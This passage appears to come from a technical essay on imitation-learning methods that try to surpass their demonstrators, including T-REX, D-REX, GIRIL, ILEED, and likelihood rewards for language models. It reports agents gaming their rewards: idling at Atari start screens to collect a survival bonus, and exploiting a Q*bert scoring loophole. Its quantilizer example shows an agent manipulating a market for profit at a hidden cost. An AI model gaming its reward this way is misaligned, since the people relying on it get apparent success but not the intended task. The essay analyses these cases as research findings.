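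T-REX agents beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score on four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent scored 221. On the eighth game, Hero, the agent scored zero, while the demonstrator scored 13,235. In tests with simulated robots, the HalfCheetah in the weakest set of recordings crawled no further than 12.5 units. The agent crawled in the same style but faster, covering 46.9 units. On the four-legged Ant, the agent trained on the better of two sets of recordings covered 7 units, while the best demonstration covered 55. The learned reward correlated only weakly with the true reward on Ant.

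All of these demonstrators were weak by design. On HalfCheetah, the best demonstration that T-REX ever received covered 90 units, the agent that learned from it covered 143, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. So T-REX closed part of the gap between a half-trained agent and a fully trained one. The experiments don't test whether a ranking would help an agent surpass a strong expert.

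The ranking need not be accurate. The researchers paid online workers to compare pairs of game recordings, and the workers' labels were correct for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. It also worked on most robot tasks when the researchers instead ranked the recordings by when the learning program had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. With recordings of human novices, it beat the best novice score on three of five games, including Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210), but it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600.

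T-REX uses poor demonstrations to teach its network what to avoid. Adding the same demonstrations to the training data of a likelihood reward would make the poor behavior more probable under the model, and so increase its reward.

### Making the ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, clones a policy from unranked demonstrations, then runs the clone with a fraction of its actions replaced by random ones. The Atari experiments used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, with 20 games at each. D-REX ranks these 100 games on the assumption that less noise means better play, and passes them to T-REX. The resulting reward is positive for anything that becomes rarer as noise increases, such as returning the ball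 in Breakout, and zero for anything equally common at every level.

The same paper has a theorem about when an agent trained on an estimated reward is sure to beat its demonstrator. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of a state such as speed or height, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The agent's expected return exceeds the demonstrations' average if

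J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J(π\*) is the best achievable return and J(D) is the demonstrations' average return, so the left side is the room for improvement. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference, across all features, between how much of a feature the agent and an optimal policy accumulate over an attempt. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the estimated reward for any state, and γ is the discount factor.

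The proof bounds how far the agent can fall short of the optimum. Accumulating the wrong features contributes at most ε_Φ, because the weights are small. Errors in the reward contribute at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) for each of the two policies, the agent's and the optimal one, hence the factor of 2. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than the sum of these bounds, the agent must outperform the demonstrator.

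With γ = 0.99, the theorem's condition multiplies reward errors by 200. If a task's best possible return is 100, the demonstrations average 60 and ε_Φ is 10, the guarantee holds only when the reward is accurate to within 0.15 in every state. If the demonstrations average 95, there is no guarantee at any accuracy, because the room for improvement is only 5, which is less than ε_Φ. The guarantee is therefore easier to get with weak demonstrators, which fits the experiments. The theorem gives no method for obtaining an accurate reward, and a designer can't check either term on the right without knowing the true reward. The condition also isn't necessary, since a Boltzmann-rational expert's log-probabilities can differ greatly from the true reward, state by state, and still have the same best policy.

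Brown and colleagues also show why demonstrations alone may leave the reward inaccurate. If an expert always takes the best of three doors, a reward of 1 for that door and 0 for the others explains this behaviour perfectly, even if one of the others is slightly worse and one is disastrous. A ranking of all three doors shows which of those two is better. In an idealised calculation, each random comparison halves the set of candidate rewards, so seven comparisons eliminate 99% of them. Real comparisons eliminate fewer because they overlap in what they rule out.

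### What the noise has to do

D-REX needs the cloned policy to be clearly better than random play, and needs its performance to fall steadily as noise increases. The researchers argue for the second condition by counting mistakes. If the clone picks the best action in a fraction β of states, then with noise ε it errs in a fraction

1 − β(1 − ε)

of them. For β = 0.6, the error rate is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The formula assumes that each state has many actions and only one good one, that β is the same everywhere, and that the states the agent visits don't depend on its earlier actions. It also treats all mistakes as equally costly.

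Even if noise makes play worse on average, it can only help in a state where the clone always repeats the same expert mistake. If one of four actions is correct, random play picks it a quarter of the time and the clone never does. D-REX still ranks the noisier games lower, so the learned reward may favour the mistake. Adding noise can show which of the demonstrator's habits separate it from a random player, but not which of those habits are bad.

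The assumption held up well in practice. On two robot tasks and seven Atari games, the clones' average true scores fell almost steadily towards the level of random play as noise increased. D-REX agents then beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. The average gain on Atari was 39%, including a heavy loss on Pong but excluding Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On six of the seven Atari games, the agent's lowest score was also higher than the demonstrator's lowest.

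Two details make these results less impressive. For both T-REX and D-REX, the researchers trained three agents per Atari game and reported the one with the best true score, which a designer without access to that score couldn't do. D-REX also needed some knowledge of the games. Without it, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for each moment of survival, and some agents waited at the start screen to collect it. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings per game in which the player did nothing, and ranking them last.

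### A point for every second alive

T-REX and D-REX both map the learned Atari reward into the range from 0 to 1, so the agent receives some reward at every step. To test how much this alone could achieve, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a reward of exactly 1 per step, with no demonstrations. The table compares their scores with those of T-REX and D-REX, two systems that used different demonstrations from each other.

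| Game | T-REX: best demonstration, agent | D-REX: best demonstration, agent | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332, 3,336 | 2,216, 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32, 221 | 59, 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84, 587 | 134, 248 | 0 |
| Pong | −6, −2 | 14, −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800, 32,346 | 850, 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600, 747 | 720, 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600, 1,033 | 930, 1,123 | 624 |

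An agent trained with the constant reward outscores D-REX's best demonstration on three of the seven games and T-REX's weaker demonstrations on five. On Beam Rider it also outscores the T-REX agent. In most of these games, an agent has to shoot, dodge or return the ball to avoid dying, and it scores points while doing so. Outscoring a weak demonstrator on such a game is therefore poor evidence that the agent inferred the demonstrator's goal.

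Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because an agent can prolong either game indefinitely by doing nothing, so it learns nothing useful from a constant reward. On Enduro, T-REX scored 587, seven times the best demonstration, and D-REX scored almost twice as much as a better demonstration. Both methods also beat the demonstrations on Seaquest, by smaller margins. In these two games, the ranking evidently gave the agents some information about the task.

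An agent can score highly without having learned what the demonstrator intended. On Q\*bert, T-REX's learned reward predicted true returns poorly, yet the agent scored forty times as high as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that none of the demonstrations contained. The learned reward doesn't seem to have led the agent to this trick.

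### Paying the agent to surprise the model

GIRIL, the system in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, starts out much like a likelihood method. The researchers train a model on the demonstrations to predict the next game frame from the current frame and the action. But the agent's reward is the model's error:

reward = c × ‖predicted frame − actual frame‖²

where c is a positive constant. The model treats the probability of a frame as proportional to exp(−c × squared error), so the reward is the negative of a log-likelihood, apart from a constant. With c = 1, a familiar transition with a squared error of 0.1 earns the agent 0.1, and a strange one with an error of 2 earns it 2. A likelihood reward from the same model would be −0.1 and −2. GIRIL isn't the exact opposite of a system such as VIPER, because its model also sees the agent's action. It therefore measures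 surprise at how the game responded, whereas VIPER's likelihoods also reflect what the expert would have chosen to do.

In many Atari games, seeking novelty is a fair substitute for seeking points, because an agent that plays well reaches later screens that do not appear in the demonstrations. Bad play keeps returning the agent to the opening screens, which the model already predicts well.

Zhao and colleagues' system, ILDE, combines this reward with two others. One is the imitation reward from VAIL, a variant of Ho and Ermon's adversarial method that limits how much information the discriminator can use. The other is a bonus for visiting states unlike those the agent has recently visited. The table gives average scores on six games as multiples of the expert's score.

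| Game | VAIL | GIRIL | ILDE without imitation reward | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.05 | 4.44 | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Demon Attack | 0.11 | 8.21 | 6.91 | 7.31 |
| Battle Zone | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.95 | 2.64 |
| Q\*bert | 0.60 | 12.25 | 8.67 | 11.30 |
| Krull | 1.22 | 3.21 | 4.22 | 3.64 |
| Star Gunner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Average | 0.37 | 4.87 | 4.71 | 5.33 |

Removing the imitation reward from ILDE lowers its average only from 5.33 to 4.71, while removing GIRIL's prediction-error reward lowers it to 0.64. Nearly all of the advantage over the expert therefore depends on the prediction-error reward. But giving that reward more weight isn't always better. On Beam Rider, cutting its weight from 20 to 2 raised the score from 8,973 to 12,600.

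The demonstrations were also too short for the agent to learn much from them. Each consisted of a tenth of the play up to the expert's first lost life, or about 12 steps on Star Gunner. When Zhao and colleagues made half of the expert's actions random in the Beam Rider demonstrations, ILDE's score fell only from 11,453 to 10,735. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that the agent had learned little from the expert's skill.

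### How good was the expert?

Scores relative to an expert depend on how the researchers trained the expert. For both GIRIL and ILDE, the expert was a program trained on the true score for 10 million steps, while the imitating agents trained on their own rewards for 50 million. The expert may not have finished learning, and an agent trained on the true score for 50 million steps might well have beaten it too.

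The recipe also gave inconsistent results. The Q\*bert expert averaged 13,442 in GIRIL's original tests but only 6,246 in Zhao and colleagues' later tests. GIRIL scored 76,491 in the later tests, which is about 12 times the weaker expert's average but under 6 times the stronger one's. Using the stronger expert as the baseline for Q\*bert would lower GIRIL's average across six games from 4.87 times the expert's score to about 3.8 times. Scores also varied widely between training runs. ILDE averaged 70,566 on Q\*bert with a standard deviation of 75,310, and its narrow lead on Star Gunner is much smaller than the variation between runs.

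GIRIL's original paper reports scores of up to five times the demonstration's. That figure comes from comparing the agent's full games with a demonstration that stops when the expert first loses a life. On Seaquest, the agent scored 2,022 and the demonstration 440, but the expert averaged 1,899 when it played to the end. Compared with the expert's full games, GIRIL scored higher on all six games, by 0.2% on Kung Fu Master, 7% on Seaquest, between 23% and 35% on three others, and 218% on Q\*bert.

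The agents rewarded only for survival, at one point per step, also outscored these experts. They scored 5,584 on Beam Rider and 17,074 on Q\*bert, nearly three times what Zhao and colleagues' experts scored on each. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that the experts' scores on those two games were easy to beat.

Novelty matters less outside Atari. GIRIL's original tests included two pole-balancing tasks, where the agent scored 990 against the demonstrator's 1,000 and 9,165 against 9,355. A balanced pole looks much the same from one moment to the next, so there is little novelty to find. The agent may have done well because its reward is never negative, which makes it worthwhile to keep the pole up longer.

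Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on four simulated robot tasks:

| Task | VAIL | GIRIL | ILDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −499 | −60 | −51 |
| Hopper | 1,264 | 1,447 | 1,878 |
| Walker2d | 879 | 997 | 998 |
| HumanoidStandup | 52,635 | 76,134 | 77,887 |

ILDE leads on all four, but only slightly on most. The published scores don't include the expert's, so readers can't tell from them whether the agent surpassed it. For comparison, Kim and colleagues' experts scored about 3,600 on Hopper and 5,000 on Walker, though their set-up may have differed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on tasks that reward novelty, and that its success isn't due only to extrapolating the expert's intentions.

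They also prove a performance guarantee for a theoretical version of ILDE. Apart from an error due to the limited demonstrations, its total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks. But they measure the shortfall against the best policy for the combined objective, which includes the novelty reward. We can't infer anything about the true score from the guarantee unless novelty and score rise together, and the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

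### Knowing who made which recording

A large collection of demonstrations usually comes from many people of unequal skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add only a label on each recording that identifies who made it. Their system, ILEED, assumes that there is one ideal policy, π\*, and that every demonstrator follows a blurred version of it:

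P(action a in state s) = ρ × π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

The expertise level, ρ, is 1 for someone who follows the ideal policy exactly and 0 for someone who acts at random. It depends on both the person and the state, so one player can be strong in openings and another in endgames. ILEED fits the ideal policy and all the expertise levels together by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions.

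Suppose a position has four possible moves, one of which is best. A player with ρ = 0.8 finds the best move 85% of the time and makes each of the others 5% of the time. For a player with ρ = 0.2, the figures are 40% and 20%. If the strong player chooses a move, the odds that it is the best one, relative to any given alternative, rise 17-fold. A weak player's choice only doubles them. With the labels, one strong player therefore just outweighs four weak players who all choose the same other move, because four doublings raise the odds 16-fold. A cloned policy trained on the same five choices without labels would choose the weak players' move 80% of the time.

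ILEED estimates each demonstrator's skill without labels showing who is strong. It rates demonstrators highly if their actions closely fit a shared policy, and low if their actions look random. As a result, it counts a bad habit that many demonstrators share as skill.

There is also an ambiguity that more data from a single state can't resolve. Someone who goes left 70% of the time and right 30% may be following an ideal policy that mixes the two in those proportions, or the ideal policy may be always to go left and the person has an expertise level of 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can tell such cases apart if it is given the skills each state requires and the states overlap enough in those skills. A person's record in some states then limits what their expertise level can be in others.

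ILEED outperformed other learning methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included grid worlds, robot tasks and chess endgames. Its average improvement over them was 7% and its largest was 60%. Beliaev and colleagues also report that the learned policy can outperform even the best demonstrator, which makes sense if different people are best in different states, because the policy can combine their strengths. ILEED stays closer to likelihood than the other additions to plain imitation. It maximises the probability of the recordings without practising in the environment, and it improves on the demonstrators by attributing part of what they did to error.

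### Giving the agent the true reward

The most direct source of extra information is the task's own reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's DIIQN learns from this reward and from expert recordings that show states but not actions, so the agent has to find out through practice which of its own actions produce the changes in the recordings. A confidence measure compares the agent's performance with the quality of the expert's guidance, and shifts learning towards the agent's own experience when the expert has nothing more to teach it.

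An extended version handles agents that can't make any of the expert's moves. For example, the expert may move along the rows and columns of a grid while the agent can only move diagonally. The agent looks for later states that both can reach and uses those as its guide. With this method, agents learned up to 64% faster than with the alternatives.

DIIQN's returns were up to 130% higher than those of DQN, a standard algorithm that learned from the reward alone. This comparison measures how much expert recordings add to a true reward, not how much a true reward adds to imitation, so it doesn't show whether DIIQN beat the expert. If DQN scored 100 and DIIQN 230, DIIQN would have beaten an expert who scored 150 but not one who scored 300. The true reward lets the agent discover that an unfamiliar action earns more reward than the expert's, so the recordings mainly speed up its learning.

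### When imitation alone beat the demonstrator

The baseline results are the hardest to reconcile with an imitation ceiling. In the T-REX experiments, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method received no ranking, yet its agents travelled further than the best demonstration in all three sets of Hopper recordings (8.1 against 3.7, 11.0 against 5.4 and 12.6 against 8.0). In the D-REX experiments, it scored 2,700 on Hopper, more than D-REX and more than twice the best demonstration. VAIL beat the expert on two of the six games in GIRIL's original tests, by 17% on Beam Rider and 5% on Kung Fu Master.

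These agents were rewarded only for resembling the demonstrator, but the usual forms of that reward are positive at every step, however poor the resemblance. A Hopper attempt ends when the body falls, so an agent that stays up longer collects more reward and also travels further. On HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the attempt, the same adversarial method did worse than the best demonstration in both sets of experiments. Longer survival is therefore a plausible explanation for the Hopper results, though the published data don't include how often the Hopper demonstrators fell.

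A likelihood reward computed from discrete video codes does the opposite and favours short attempts. Adding a constant to each step's reward would reverse this without changing the model of the expert. So in tasks that can end early, a designer may raise or lower the agent's score through a choice unrelated to the demonstrations. HalfCheetah attempts have a fixed length, so this effect can't account for Neural Density Imitation's gain there.

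The methods above neither refute nor confirm the imitation ceiling for likelihood alone, because each adds something besides likelihood. VAIL, which imitates without such help, averages 0.37, about a third of its expert's score, so something other than the ceiling limited it. Testing the ceiling requires an agent that imitates well with no other source of reward, and a demonstrator whose performance can be improved on.

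## Can likelihood rewards lift language models past the text they learn from?

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate a huge collection of mostly human text. The model can then write new text and assign a probability to any text it receives, so it can supply its own likelihood reward.

Researchers train language models with two kinds of likelihood reward. A self-likelihood reward is high when the model assigns high probability to a whole response, much as VIPER's reward is high when a video model assigns high probability to the next frame. A reference-answer reward is high when the model's reasoning makes a known correct answer probable, even if few people would reason that way.

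### Fixed answers, free reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. For a question x, reasoning z and answer a, the log-probability of the whole response has two parts:

ln p(z, a|x) = ln p(z|x) + ln p(a|x, z)

A self-likelihood reward includes both parts, so unusual reasoning lowers it. A reference-answer reward drops the first part. In the second, it replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer, a\*:

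reward for z = ln P(z), where P(z) = p(a\*|x, z)

Suppose the model writes a textbook argument 20% of the time and then gives the correct answer with probability 0.3. It writes an unusual argument 0.1% of the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.95. A self-likelihood reward, which is the log-probability of the argument and correct answer together, is higher for the textbook argument (−2.81) than for the unusual one (−6.96). A reference-answer reward uses only the log-probability of the correct answer given the argument, so it is higher for the unusual argument (−0.05) than for the textbook one (−1.20).

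Designers often add a penalty, b × KL, for moving away from the original model's reasoning. If the model that computes P stays fixed, the best policy writes each argument with probability proportional to

p(z|x) × P(z)^(1/b)

The textbook argument is still 63 times as likely as the unusual one at b = 1, but the unusual one is already more likely at b = 0.2. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) sets b to 0.001 for mathematics, which leaves the reasoning almost unconstrained. However, the model can only be rewarded for the unusual argument if it writes it, and it has only about a 3% chance of doing so at least once in 32 attempts at the question.

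The skill of whoever wrote the reference answer doesn't limit the model's reasoning. Anyone can multiply two large primes and set the product as a factoring problem, even if they couldn't have found the factors themselves. But the reward needs reference answers, so a question nobody has answered gives no reward, and a wrong reference answer trains the model to repeat the mistake.

### Versions of the reward

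Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards, most of them from earlier work. In the table, P is the probability of the reference answer after one piece of reasoning.

| Reward | What the model earns |
|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 1 if its own answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | P |
| Average probability (similar to RLPR) | The average probability of each token in the reference answer |
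| Log-probability | ln P |
| Average log-probability | ln P divided by the number of tokens in the reference answer |
| JEPO | ln of the average P across a group of attempts |

P is the chance that an answer sampled after the reasoning will match the reference, so rewarding P, as VeriFree does, has the same best policy as rewarding binary correctness. It only removes the randomness of sampling one answer. JEPO corrects a bias in the plain log-probability reward. If two attempts have P of 0.9 and 0.1, the model's overall chance of success is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the plain reward averages the two logarithms and gives −1.20, which is too low.

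VIPER's video model is frozen, but here the language model that computes P is also the one being trained. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show that each log-probability update has two parts. One makes reasoning more likely if it led to a high reward, and the other directly raises the probability of the reference answer, which is ordinary imitation.

### Short answers

The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two sets of short-answer mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the reference answers without reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under greedy decoding, where the model always chose its most likely next token, with the percentage under ordinary random sampling in brackets.

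| Model and data | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Binary reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 (10.8) | 14.4 (10.0) | 42.7 (41.4) | 44.2 (41.4) | 43.3 (34.7) |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 (16.6) | 18.3 (12.0) | 55.9 (55.4) | 56.5 (53.3) | 56.8 (44.2) |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 (5.2) | 9.9 (5.1) | 28.6 (28.5) | 31.8 (28.5) | 32.4 (18.0) |
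| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 (11.0) | 11.5 (6.5) | 38.3 (38.6) | 38.7 (36.8) | 37.9 (25.8) |

With greedy decoding, the log-probability reward roughly matched the binary reward in three settings and beat it by about four points in the fourth. With random sampling, it trailed by 7 to 13 points. The logarithm heavily penalises a model for giving the right answer almost no chance, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. If it gives the right answer a 60% probability and divides the rest among wrong ones, greedy decoding always picks the right answer, but sampling picks a wrong one 40% of the time.

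Training with the reward gave far better results than supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, so rewarding the reasoning clearly added something that copying the answers did not. Part of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format. The scores also aren't evidence that the models surpassed the people who wrote the problems, because the answer key is correct by definition and the best model agreed with it 57% of the time.

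### Long answers

Many questions have no short answer that a program can check. For these, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs from NuminaMath and about 50,000 general instructions with long responses from Alpaca. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the reference text a higher probability.

| Model and data | Perplexity before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Log-probability reward | Probability reward | Reasoning tokens before and after log-probability training |
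|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 474, 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 226, 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 4.84 | 134, 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 3.66 | 84, 17 |

The plain probability reward did badly because a model is very unlikely to match a long text exactly. If a model gives each of a proof's 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so small improvements in the reasoning hardly change the reward. The logarithm of that probability, about −21, still changes noticeably with small improvements.

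The log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the models almost stopped reasoning. About five of the remaining tokens were formatting. At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to coincide with a higher probability of the reference answer, so the reward pushed the models to write less. On the short-answer problems, the reasoning also got shorter at first, but its length later recovered.

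Penalties for short reasoning, or for moving away from the original model, kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. First fine-tuning the model on answers that followed reasoning also kept the reasoning long, but the final scores were no better than with supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the model may work out a long answer internally as it writes, and so may not need separate reasoning. They also note that in the work that introduced JEPO, the method eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after training about ten times as long.

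Another, simpler reason to expect little gain here is that a proof consists mostly of reasoning, so fixing the proof as the reference answer fixes the reasoning too. The reward is highest when the model predicts one writer's argument in that writer's words, and finding a shorter or more elegant proof wouldn't improve the model's perplexity on the reference. So for long answers, the reference-answer reward comes close to plain imitation.

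### Gains from refining the reward

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the reward, because multiplying the probabilities makes the reward too sensitive to a single token. If an answer's tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the model gets without any reasoning, so that reasoning that adds nothing doesn't earn credit just because the answer is easy.

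They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and tested it on three mathematical and four other question sets. The likelihood reward raised its average score from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a reward from hand-written checking rules and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. On Llama 3.1, the likelihood reward had a larger lead over the rule-based one, scoring 42.3 to 38.5. Hand-written rules sometimes reject correct answers in unexpected wording, so a likelihood reward can beat a reward meant to check correctness directly.

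*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) starts from the log-probability reward but gives more credit to reasoning tokens that become more likely when the model can see the correct answer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 31.5% to 34.0% on mathematics and science and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general questions, compared with the plain log-probability reward. More than half of the gain on mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where the score rose from 20% to 30%.

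In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recompute the reference answer's probability after every step of reasoning. A step earns a reward only if it raises that probability above its previous high, so the model can't gain reward by lowering the probability and then restoring it. Combined with a reward for correct answers, the method beat rewarding only correct answers and format in all eight single-run comparisons, by 2 to 11 points on the four text tasks.

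### What self-likelihood can add

A self-likelihood reward has no reference answer, so the model learns only from its own probabilities. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that this can't add information to the model. It can still help because finding a good response is harder than recognising one. A model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding its most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Training on self-likelihood does some of that search in advance by sharpening p into a power of p.

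The amount of search needed depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average of 1/p(y\*|x) over questions x, where y\* is the model's most probable response to x. If y\* has a probability of 0.1 on half the questions and 0.001 on the rest, the coefficient is (10 + 1,000)/2, or 505. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples responses and checks their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. More deliberate exploration can sometimes reduce the number of samples, but the target is still the model's own most probable response, even if that response is wrong.

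In their experiments, they sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. This beat taking a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it helped on some combinations and hurt on others, sometimes because the most probable responses were short and left out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning on the selected responses made some of the gain permanent. Afterward, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on MATH was 19% higher, in relative terms, than the original model's under greedy decoding, but only 2% higher on easier arithmetic problems.

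With 50 attempts, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer, so a better way of choosing among responses could help a lot. But several of the tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, where 50 random guesses would nearly always include the right answer, so a correct answer among 50 is weak evidence that the model contains the knowledge to answer.

### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

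Power sampling, the training-free method from *Reasoning with Sampling*, here approximately samples from the fourth power of the model's distribution. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or discards the new version by a rule that favours higher likelihood. Generating a typical answer this way takes about nine times as many tokens as usual.

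Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had trained the same models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They also tested low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token separately. These are the percentages correct on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model and test | Original model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
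|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
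| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beats GRPO in five of the nine comparisons. Its 60-point lead on Phi's programming is partly because GRPO made the model worse than before. On the two Qwen models, GRPO does better in mathematics, the subject it trained them on. Low-temperature sampling alone achieves most of power sampling's gain on several tests, including MATH500 for both Qwen models.

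The limit shows most clearly when the model gets many attempts at each problem and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. On MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than the original Qwen2.5-Math model when both had a few attempts, but the gap closed as the number of attempts grew. GRPO fell behind both. Power sampling therefore seems to find, in fewer attempts, solutions that the original model would eventually have found. GRPO's result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can only sharpen the original model's distribution, because it comes from a limited training run on small models.

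Later samplers made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy at least as good as the original sampler's in 13 of 16 settings, at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cuts the delay more than tenfold. Xiao and colleagues choose the exponent separately for each question, raising it when the most common answers among the samples are also the more probable ones. Their method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math, above GRPO's 78.5%. But it takes a majority vote over many samples, while the GRPO score is for single answers, so voting may account for some of the lead.

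Talwar and colleagues doubt that the power distribution itself explains the improvement. They replaced Power-SMC's sampling with a simple rule that generates 16 drafts and periodically keeps the four most probable. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this rule and 70.6% with Power-SMC. When they trained models to match the power distribution closely, the instruction-tuned Qwen improved from 73.1% to 78.4%, its best result with any method they tried, but Phi did worse than with Power-SMC. Mild sharpening also helped the instruction-tuned Qwen solve more problems when it had many attempts. They interpret this as bringing out reasoning that the model already had but rarely used.

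All of these tests compare a model with other versions of itself, not with the people whose writing it was trained on, so a gain of 25 points over the original model could still leave it below a competent human writer. Sharpening can in principle take a model past the people it learned from, as it did for the chess models that outplayed the players they had copied.

### Human text as a fixed target

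*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, which trains a model to tell human responses from those of its own previous version, and then to write responses more like the human ones. The process converges only when the model's distribution equals the human one. The paper concludes that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance, and proposes a changing target to go beyond it.

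For a fully converged model, this is again the λ = 1 ceiling, set at the human average. A model that starts below that level can still improve a great deal before reaching it, and SPIN outperformed some models trained on additional human data or AI feedback.

The power-sampling results suggest one response to SPIN's claim: sharpening the model after it has matched the human distribution. The reference-answer results suggest another: using human text as the target only for the final answer, not for the reasoning. With this second approach, the model can learn a method that no human writer used, if someone can supply the answer.

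## How does staying near expert behaviour limit harm?

A model that finds methods no human has used may also cause harm no human has caused. If experts rarely do anything disastrous, an agent that behaves much as they do should rarely do so either. The quantilizer turns this intuition into a mathematical bound, which also applies to any other agent that never makes a behaviour much more probable than the expert does. The bound fully covers an agent trained on a likelihood reward at λ = 1, but even mild sharpening makes it useless over long tasks.

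### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 for tasks where the utility function leaves out something the designer cares about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that human traders would choose. It ranks the plans by utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the plans' relative probabilities.

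Suppose traders choose among four plans, and the utility function counts only profit:

| Plan | Traders' probability | Profit | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | 4 | 0 |
| Research individual shares | 19% | 6 | 0 |
| Manipulate the market | 1% | 20 | 100 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the most profitable 10% of the distribution. Manipulation fills one percentage point of that and research fills the other nine, so the agent manipulates the market 10% of the time. Other values of q give these averages:

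| q | Profit | Hidden cost | Profit minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 1 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 5.08 | 2 | 3.08 |
| 0.1 | 7.40 | 10 | −2.60 |
| 0.01 | 20.00 | 100 | −80.00 |

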